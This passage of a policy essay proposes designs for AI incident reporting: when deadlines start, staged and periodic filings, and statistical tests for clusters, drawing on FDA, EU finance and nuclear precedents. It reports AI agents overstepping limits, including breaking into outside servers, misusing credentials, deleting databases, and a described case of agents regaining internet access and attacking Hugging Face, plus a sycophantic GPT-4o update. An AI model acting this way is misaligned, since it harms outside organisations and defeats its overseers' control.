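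These assurances protect the act of reporting, but a developer could still face a fine or a claim for damages over the incident, based on the facts it reported. US aviation law offers a possible compromise. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's formal accident reports out of civil damages cases but lets lawyers use the factual findings of the Board's investigators. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's candid analysis of its mistakes without hiding the basic facts from victims.

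A developer can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if developers have to report only when they carry out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, they have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. The same is true of monitoring, so a law would need minimum standards for that too.

Penalties for late reports have to be believable. Worst Pills, Best Pills notes that the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturer fails to report adverse events. But taking a useful drug from patients over late paperwork would be drastic, and companies probably know the agency is unlikely to do it. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* reports that Rita Redberg, then the editor of JAMA Internal Medicine, said companies had faced no disciplinary action for late reports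 and thought this encouraged delay.

Very large fines for lateness could also backfire, because a developer that has already missed the deadline might say nothing and hope nobody finds out. A modest fine for late filing and a much larger one for concealment would give it a reason to come forward. False reports need separate treatment. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exception matters for early notices, which will often contain mistakes.

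The employee who reads the transcript may not be the one who decides whether to report it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

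These protections work best when the law clearly requires a report. If an employee thinks a break-in was serious but it falls outside SB 53's narrow definition, failing to report it may not violate the act. To be protected, the employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. A simple additional safeguard would be to let the internal reviewer record a dissent and require the developer to include it in the periodic report.

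### When the clock starts

A deadline can run from the first sign of an incident, from when the developer reasonably believes it was serious, or from confirmation. The choice of starting point can matter more than the length of the deadline.

For example, an agent breaks into another company's server on day 0. The developer's monitor raises an alert on day 3. On day 6 a reviewer reads the transcript during triage and concludes that a break-in probably happened. Engineers confirm it with the server's owner on day 20.

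| Clock starts at | Starting day | 72-hour limit ends | 15-day limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, counted from the first alert | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 18 |
| Reasonable belief | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 21 |
| Confirmation | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 35 |

Suppose a developer receives an alert on day 3 and confirms a break-in on day 20. A 15-day limit that starts at the alert ends on day 18, five days before a 72-hour limit that starts at confirmation. New York's 72 hours reportedly run from the developer's determination that an incident occurred, so New York's rule could produce a later report than California's 15 days from discovery. But "discovery" is also ambiguous. If the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the break-in, California's deadline would move from day 18 to day 35.

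Starting the clock at the first alert gives the regulator the earliest notice, but the developer would have to investigate every false alarm within three days or report it. Starting it at confirmation avoids this but gives the developer a reason to investigate slowly, and victims may need help long before the developer is certain.

Reasonable belief is the best starting point for most incidents, but a developer can delay forming a belief by leaving alerts unread. The US rule on breaches of health records deals with this by counting a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Similarly, under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, if a technician notices a problem and a supervisor reviews it only later, the deadline for the written report runs from the day the technician noticed it.

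An AI rule could also limit the time allowed for triage. Suppose the clock started when the developer formed a reasonable belief or five days after the alert, whichever came first. In the example, the notice would still be due on day 9. If nobody had read the alert until day 30, the developer would already have missed the deadline on day 11. The limit would apply only to alerts that turned out to be serious, so the developer would not have to report false alerts.

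European drug trials use a more concrete starting point. Under *Annex III Safety Reporting*, day 0 is when the sponsor receives the minimum information for a case, such as the patient, the reporter, the reaction and the drug. For AI, the minimum could be a model, an affected person or system, a listed event and a source for the allegation. An inspector could check when the developer had all four without working out what its staff believed.

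The regulator needs the dates to check this. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a template for high-risk systems, has separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the company became aware that it was reportable. In the example, a developer might enter days 0, 3 and 6. If it entered day 20 instead of day 6, the regulator could ask why triage had taken 17 days.

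### Filing in stages

A developer can report early without knowing everything if the rule lets it add to the report later. Reporting rules in finance, cybersecurity and nuclear power all allow this.

| Rule | First notice | Update | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU finance) | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 72 hours of the first notice | Within a month of the latest update |
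| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within a month of the 72-hour update, or of resolving an incident that is still under way |
| US nuclear power | Within 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event | As conditions change | Within 60 days of discovery |

DORA combines two starting points. The four-hour limit encourages a bank to report as soon as it has classified an incident, and the 24-hour limit discourages it from delaying classification. However, a bank that classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours still has four hours from that decision to report it. The 24-hour limit is therefore less strict than it looks, and a supervisor still has to ask whether the bank had a good reason for the delay.

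In the first notice under NIS2, a company only has to say, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour update adds a first assessment of severity and impact. Where possible, the authorities should respond within 24 hours of the first notice, with guidance if the company asks for it. This gives companies a practical reason to report early.

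At US nuclear plants, the deadline depends on the type of event. Operators have one hour to report a declared emergency, four hours for a shutdown that their licence requires, and eight hours for a seriously degraded safety barrier. They notify the regulator by telephone, and a later written report explains the cause, the corrective action and any similar earlier events at the plant. Operators can usually tell which category applies before they understand the cause.

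Staged filing also needs a way to withdraw a report. Nuclear operators can retract a notice if they find that the event was not reportable, and DORA has a procedure for reclassifying an incident as non-major if it never met the criteria. In the server break-in example, the developer would send a short notice by day 9 with the time, the model and the affected system. If it learned on day 20 that the server belonged to its own customer, who had approved the login, it would withdraw the notice and explain why.

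Withdrawals would be common if developers reported at the right level of suspicion. In the invented quarter used earlier to set the cut-off, 14 of the 100 expedited reports were serious cases, so developers might withdraw the other 86. A regulator that treated each withdrawal as a mistake would teach developers to wait for confirmation. The regulator should still keep the withdrawn notices and check a sample, because a developer could withdraw a correct but embarrassing report.

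The evidence has to last long enough for such a check. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers that sign it to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years. Reports also need a label for their stage, because without one a regulator could mistake an update for a second incident. According to act legal, one would expect the Commission's template for general-purpose models to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

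*Annex III Safety Reporting* also covers cases that get worse. If a reaction first seemed less serious but turns out to be fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must report this within seven days of finding out and complete the report within another eight. An AI rule needs a similar deadline for incidents that a developer first assigned to the periodic report. Otherwise, a developer that learned in week two that a minor login error had exposed hospital records might not report the exposure until the end of the quarter.

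One incident can also start several of these clocks. DLA Piper notes that a company using AI in an energy grid might have to notify separate authorities under the AI Act, NIS2 and a third EU law on critical services. The draft guidance avoids some of this duplication in finance, where companies already reporting under DORA would need an additional AI Act report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A shared form for the first notice would reduce the work further, since the authorities mostly need the same few facts on the first day.

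### How often companies file late

Even a well-designed clock works only if companies meet the deadline. In *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (2015), Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic examined more than 1.6 million initial reports that the FDA received from January 2004 to June 2014, all subject to the 15-day deadline for marketed drugs. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), 160,383 reports, or 9.94%, arrived late, and 40,464 of these involved a death.

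Companies were somewhat slower to report deaths. They reported 88% of fatal events on time and about 90% of others, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the patient's age and sex, the type of reporter and whether the report was electronic. The gap was wider for long delays. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) reports that almost 6% of fatal cases took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the rest.

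Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may have spent longer verifying deaths, although the rule does not allow extra time for this. If so, some companies were in effect starting the clock at confirmation instead of first receipt. AI developers may be tempted to do the same with their most serious incidents, because they most want to be sure about those.

The true rate of late reporting may be higher, because the study relied on the companies' own dates and covered only events on the fast clock. Andrews notes that a company can escape the deadline by calling an event less than serious or by changing its record of when it received the information. The FDA has sent warning letters about both practices. An either-party rule makes the first practice harder, because someone outside the company also judges the event.

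Medical devices have a worse record. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers generally had 30 days to report. The figures in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* break down as follows:

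| Time from manufacturer's notice to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release opens by saying that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total includes 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. The 600,497 reports known to be late are about 16% of those with valid dates.

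Unlike the drug companies, device makers were less likely to report deaths late than other events. At least 7.4% of reports about deaths were late, compared with 12.8% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. But among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. The study could not determine why manufacturers were late or how much harm the delays caused.

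About two-thirds of the late reports took more than 180 days, so a slightly longer deadline would not have made most of them on time. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. A regulator could therefore have fixed much of the problem by inspecting a few companies. Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, one company's backlog could similarly delay much of the AI incident record.

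The undated reports are easier to prevent. An online form can reject a report without valid dates for the incident, the first alert and the end of triage, while letting the developer mark uncertain dates as estimates. AI regulators may also be able to check these dates more easily than the FDA can, because a monitoring system normally records when it raised an alert. An auditor can compare that time with the date in the report if the developer has kept the log.

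## What goes into the periodic report

Incidents that do not need fast notice would go in a periodic report, which no frontier AI law yet requires. Drug companies, device makers and banks already report minor events in batches, and their practice is a good guide to what an AI report should contain. That practice also includes a serious failure, because for about two decades the FDA accepted batched reports about medical devices and doctors could not see those reports.

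### What the developer would file

| Part | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| Counts | Incidents of each type, for each model and product, with tests listed separately |
| Usage | The number of sessions and test runs that produced those incidents |
| New kinds of event | A description of the first case of any type not reported before |
| Random sample | Full accounts of incidents that the regulator picks |
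| Reclassified incidents | Each incident whose seriousness has changed since the last report, with the reason |
| Corrective steps | What the developer changed, when, and whether the incidents became rarer |

Periodic reports should include usage figures alongside incident counts. If a developer's agents delete 40 customer databases in one quarter and 60 in the next, but sessions grow from 20 million to 40 million, the rate falls from 2 per million sessions to 1.5. Gailmard and colleagues list the need for usage data among the unsolved problems of their own proposal, because regulators can't judge the size of a risk from incident reports unless they also know how often people use the model.

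The closest existing precedent is a quarterly reporting programme for medical device malfunctions. According to FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, a manufacturer files a separate summary for each combination of brand, device model and type of problem, and states how many malfunctions it covers. An AI developer could do the same for each combination of model version, product and type of incident. A single total for "agent errors" would hide a rise in stolen credentials if formatting mistakes fell by the same amount.

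The programme also requires an individual report for the first malfunction of a type that the manufacturer has not reported for that device, according to FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024). This is sensible because the regulator gets a full account of each type of problem before later cases go into the summary.

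If a malfunction reported in a summary later turns out to have involved a death or serious injury, the manufacturer has 30 days to report it individually. It must also subtract the event from the earlier summary to avoid counting it twice. Under the same rule, if an AI developer reported 12 minor login errors and then learned that one had exposed hospital records, it would send an expedited report on that error and correct the earlier count to 11.

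The random sample lets the regulator check the developer's classifications. The regulator should choose the cases from a numbered list after the developer has filed its counts, so that the developer can't prepare those cases in advance. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one misclassified serious incident, the regulator would need a sample of about 60 accounts if 5% of the listed cases were misclassified, and about 300 if 1% were. The list should include flagged episodes that the developer dismissed, because they would otherwise not appear in any count.

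### Monthly, quarterly or annual

A longer period makes a change in the rate easier to see but delays the news. Suppose a type of incident normally happens four times a month, and the regulator investigates any count so high that chance would produce it only about 2% of the time. If the true rate doubles, the periods compare as follows:

| Period | Usual count | Average count after doubling | Count that prompts an investigation | Chance that one report reveals the change |
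|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 4 | 8 | 9 or more | 41% |
| Quarter | 12 | 24 | 20 or more | 82% |
| Year | 48 | 96 | 63 or more | Over 99% |

An annual report would almost certainly reveal the change, but perhaps a year after it began, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A single month's count would probably miss it. Over a quarter, though, three monthly counts have a 79% chance of prompting at least one investigation, which is almost as high as the quarterly total's chance, and they often prompt it earlier. Monthly counts would also raise the chance of a false alarm from 2% to about 6% a quarter.

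The main argument against monthly reports is therefore the work they take. A developer can produce counts and usage figures largely from its own database, but people have to write the full accounts and explain the corrective steps. The best arrangement is probably to send the figures monthly, as robotaxi operators already do for minor crashes, and the full report quarterly, within 30 days of the end of the quarter. Monthly counting also suits developers that delete customers' data after 30 days, because it would require them to classify each incident while they still have the transcript.

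An annual report is enough for tracking slow trends and reviewing the categories themselves, but it would be a poor choice as the only report on a new model.

### What a batch can show

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began complaining online. Some found the new version annoying, and others posted conversations in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update by April 29. Any one bad conversation might have been a fluke, but many people had noticed the same fault. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue for collecting individual reports systematically.

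This fault was also easy to notice, because it affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults affect few people and would never spread on social media. Their example is an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments and tends to make mistakes when a patient must take medicine on a schedule. A doctor who corrected one such note would probably think of it as a typing error, but a hospital that collected the corrections could see what they had in common.

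Drug-safety analysts look for such patterns with the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how large a share of one product's reports concern a given problem with the share for all other products:

**ratio = (reports of the problem for this product ÷ all its reports) ÷ (reports of the problem for other products ÷ all their reports)**

Suppose a regulator has these reports about AI models:

| | Misuse of credentials | Everything else | Total |
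|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 50 | 8,950 | 9,000 |

Misuse of credentials makes up 3% of Model A's reports and about 0.56% of other models' reports, a ratio of 5.4. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 3.5 to 8.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nobody could have seen this difference from any one of the 30 reports, and Model A's developer couldn't have seen it either, because it doesn't have its competitors' reports.

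But the ratio doesn't prove that Model A misuses credentials more often. If people used Model A in 60 million sessions and the other models in 100 million, the rate would be the same for both, at one case per 2 million sessions. The ratio would be high only because Model A caused fewer problems of other kinds. It could also be high because Model A's developer has a better monitor, or because its customers give it more passwords.

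The ratio can also miss a real problem. Another 5,000 reports of Model A deleting files would lower its share of credential reports to 0.5% and its ratio to 0.9, even though it had misused just as many credentials. If every model misused credentials equally often, all of them would have a ratio of about 1, however frequent the misuse. A high ratio is a good reason to read the 30 full accounts and ask for usage figures, but it doesn't by itself show that the model misuses credentials more often than others.

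### Testing reports as they arrive

A regulator that recalculates such ratios every week will eventually see an alarming one by chance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that repeatedly analyzing the same data as it accumulates is a form of multiple testing and needs a correction. The 2022 paper notes that the FDA often uses a method called MaxSPRT for this.

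Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a related test of whether one group of people is over-represented among those who report harm from a system. The regulator needs to know each group's share of all users. It chooses a factor, such as 2, and tests whether any group's share of the reports is more than that many times its share of users.

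One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose 10% of a model's sessions use a web browser, and the regulator wants to know whether these sessions produce more than 20% of incident reports. The regulator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that each report will involve a browser. If it does, the money grows by 40%; if not, it shrinks by 10%. If exactly 20% of reports involve a browser, the bets break even on average. If half do, the money reaches $200 after about 46 reports.

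If nothing is wrong, the chance of ever reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, however often the regulator looks. The regulator could therefore test 20 groups at once and keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 10%. In the real test, the size of the bet changes as evidence comes in.

Dai and colleagues tried three versions on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. All three identified men aged 18 to 29 as the first over-represented group. Depending on the version and the factor, this took 34 to 111 reports, which had arrived between February 22 and April 20, 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which illness to look for, although doctors had already published some individual cases by then.

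The test was much slower on simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, which involved 115 groups with smaller differences between them. At the highest factor tested, 1.8, the betting version needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports on average. An AI regulator might never receive that many about one model.

A group may also be over-represented among reports because it complains more readily, even if it isn't harmed more often. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this if the regulator can limit how much more readily a group might report. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it reports its harms at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But the regulator can't work out the 1.25 from reports alone. In one mortgage simulation, where the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, the fastest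 version of their test flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal.

### When minor incidents together need fast notice

A developer that finds a dangerous pattern shouldn't save it for the end of the quarter. It should send one expedited report on the whole group when several minor incidents appear to share a cause and any of these conditions holds:

- Treated as one incident, they would meet the seriousness threshold.
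- There are at least five in a quarter, at twice the usual rate per session or more, and chance would produce so many less than 1% of the time.
- The same behaviour has reached the systems of two or more outside organisations without their permission.
- The incidents have started again after the developer said it had fixed the cause.

The numbers are a starting point, and a regulator should revise them once it has a year of data. As an example of the second condition, suppose a developer usually has 4 incidents of one type per 10 million sessions. In a quarter with 20 million sessions, it would expect 8. If it had 17, it would have to report, because 17 or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. With 40 million sessions, it would expect 16, so 17 would be ordinary. A developer that tracked 50 types of incident this way should expect a false alarm at most about once every two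 quarters.

The third condition might have produced a warning before the Hugging Face breach. By the end of May 2026, OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki and, if the outside researchers are right, tried to exploit RubyGems. That would be two outside organisations about six weeks before the attack. A report under the fourth condition might have come too late. The agents regained internet access on July 8, so with a 72-hour deadline it could have arrived as late as July 11, the day the break-in began.

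Even the third condition depends on someone connecting the incidents. A developer would therefore need one shared register of minor incidents and a named person to check it every week. The clock for the expedited report should start no later than the first weekly check after the incidents meet one of the conditions, even if no one noticed.

After that report, the regulator will want to know whether the fix works. When a device maker has to act urgently to prevent substantial harm, it must report the problem to the FDA within five working days. It must then report every later malfunction of the same kind individually until the agency is satisfied with the fix. For AI, that could mean hundreds of reports, so a weekly count would usually be enough.

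### Standing conditions and tolerances

Some harm never forms a cluster because it is always present. The best-known example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental-health emergency. Gomez and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic study of "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The term means, roughly, the risk that the model will distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

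These figures can't be compared, because one counts people in a week, the other counts conversations, and they measure different things. Neither shows how much harm the model caused, since some people would have been in crisis anyway. A more useful figure for OpenAI's case would be the share of those conversations in which the model made matters worse, for example by agreeing with a delusion.

Banks expect some fraud every month, so they monitor losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI: first agree on the categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. They warn that if regulators skip the first steps, each developer will in effect choose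 its own baseline.

For example, a regulator and a developer could agree on a baseline of 0.07% and require an expedited report if the figure stayed above 0.08% for two weeks. If 0.07% is about 500,000 people, an increase of even 0.01 percentage points adds about 71,000.

Detecting a difference between 0.07% and 0.08% takes a large sample. Among 100,000 randomly chosen users, the developer would expect to find 70 with such signs, give or take 16, so it couldn't reliably tell the two rates apart. With 1.5 million users, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.004 percentage points, which is small enough.

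The regulator should compare each figure with a fixed starting year as well as with the previous quarter, because a slow, steady rise could otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose the tolerance is a 10% rise on the previous quarter. A rate that grows by 5% every quarter would never exceed the tolerance, but after three years it would be about 80% higher. When a developer changes the AI model that identifies these conversations, it should also run the old and new versions on the same sample, so that people can tell a change in users from a change in measurement.

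A tolerance can also make existing harm look acceptable. A bank that keeps fraud steady has at least limited its losses, but when half a million people show signs of a crisis each week, keeping that number steady is not obviously good enough. The developer should explain in the periodic report what it is doing to reduce the number, even in quarters when it stays within the limit.

### The device reports that doctors could not see

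The FDA's failure began with a reasonable attempt to deal with too many reports. After scandals over under-reporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and the FDA began receiving thousands of reports a month, which about 15 people had to review. KFF Health News's *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* quotes Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, who said many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing".

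Under the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme, a company could ask to be exempted from filing individual reports on well-known problems with a particular device. It instead sent the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could check for new problems or sudden increases. Companies still had to report each death individually. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, dates the programme to 1997 and counts 108 exemptions. Kessler says it launched in 2000.

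The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the public database where doctors and engineers look up device problems. At first the FDA published a list of the exempted devices, but later stopped. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were among the first devices in it. After one locked up during an appendix operation, surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE, the public database, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000.

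A later FDA count gives a less extreme proportion. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reports that more than 56,000 of nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018, about 51%, were not public. This count includes staples as well as staplers, and companies had reported many staple problems publicly, so a surgeon who looked up only "stapler" would still have seen very few reports.

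The programme covered much more than staplers. KFF Health News found that it had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. From 2017, the FDA required a public companion report with each quarter's total and began withdrawing exemptions, but RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, cites FDA figures of more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports for the first nine months of 2018. Staplers lost their exemption in February 2019. The FDA then revoked the last 13 exemptions and released the old data. *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019) gives the date as June 21, 2019. KFF Health News puts the release at 5.7 million reports, while the FDA now gives a total of more than 6 million events.

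In May 2019, an expert panel unanimously recommended stricter regulation of surgical staplers for internal use, which the FDA had kept in its lowest-risk class, along with tongue depressors. In October 2021, FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) moved them up a class and required companies to submit them for review before sale. Some commenters asked the agency to weigh the malfunctions against the large number of operations that use staplers. That request was fair, and it is another reason to collect usage figures.

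### The programme that replaced it

The quarterly malfunction programme, which began in 2018, avoids several of these mistakes. It excludes deaths and serious injuries. Its summaries appear in MAUDE, and the form now has a field for the number of events each summary covers. That field matters because, under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, a single public report on pelvic mesh could represent as many as 1,175 injured patients.

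The FDA can also take the privilege away by demanding individual reports on a device if there is a public health problem, or by barring a manufacturer that breaks the rules. Device types generally have to be at least two years old to qualify, according to Hogan Lovells' *CDRH Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018). Two years would be too long for AI, since developers may replace a model sooner, but a regulator could ask for more detailed reports during a new model's first three months.

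A device malfunction is reportable if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The programme's quarterly summaries are therefore largely a record of near misses, which the frontier AI laws mostly leave out.

The program still has critics. Michael Carome of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told KFF Health News that it was another case of making things easier for industry at the expense of public health. More than 5,600 types of device were eligible at the start, including heart valves and stents. A doctor can now see how many times a device failed, but has less detail about each failure.

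### Publication, spot checks and readers

An AI regulator should publish the counts and usage figures from every periodic report, along with a short description of each new type of incident. Keeping counts secret can do more harm than not collecting them, because people assume the public record is complete. A former device-company manager told KFF Health News that sales staff could print only the public reports and ignore the rest. California's planned annual summary would be public but would cover only critical safety incidents. Until the developer has fixed the flaw, the regulator can withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack.

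Spot checks matter most for the events that everyone considers routine. The FDA put surgical stapler malfunctions in spreadsheets because it thought it understood them, and reviewers who saw only the spreadsheets had little reason to question that. If they had read a few dozen full accounts each quarter, chosen at random, they would have seen that some of these "well-known" malfunctions left patients bleeding heavily during surgery.

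Publication and spot checks don't help if nobody acts on what they reveal. The FDA had the stapler reports all along, and one of its officials, Lori Brown, wrote in a surgical journal in 2004 that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 of them in the first 28 months. Staplers still stayed in the lowest-risk class for another 17 years.

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and compared 11 American reporting systems before proposing one for AI. They recommend that one office receive all the reports and pass each to the agency with the right expertise, so a report about an AI fault in a medical device would go to the FDA. Outside researchers would have access to anonymised data. They cite RADAR, a partnership in which academics investigated drug reactions and found some, including reactions to cancer treatments, faster than the FDA did alone.

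They would also protect developers from penalties for incidents reported promptly and openly, unless there was wilful negligence or misconduct. They want the reporting criteria reviewed regularly, perhaps by giving the criteria an expiry date.

The weak point of the proposed system is that reports of milder harm would be voluntary. A regulator could not calculate a rate from them, because the count would depend on which companies chose to take part. It would be better to require periodic reports from developers and keep reporting voluntary for users and business customers. The regulator could then check each set of reports against the other. If customers reported 200 deleted databases in a quarter and the developer reported 5, the regulator could ask about that discrepancy first.

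Someone at the regulator should have to answer each periodic report publicly within a fixed time, say 60 days. The answer could be a single page listing which patterns the staff examined, which full accounts they read and what they asked the developer to change. If the page were missing or were the same every quarter, outsiders could see that nobody was reading the reports.
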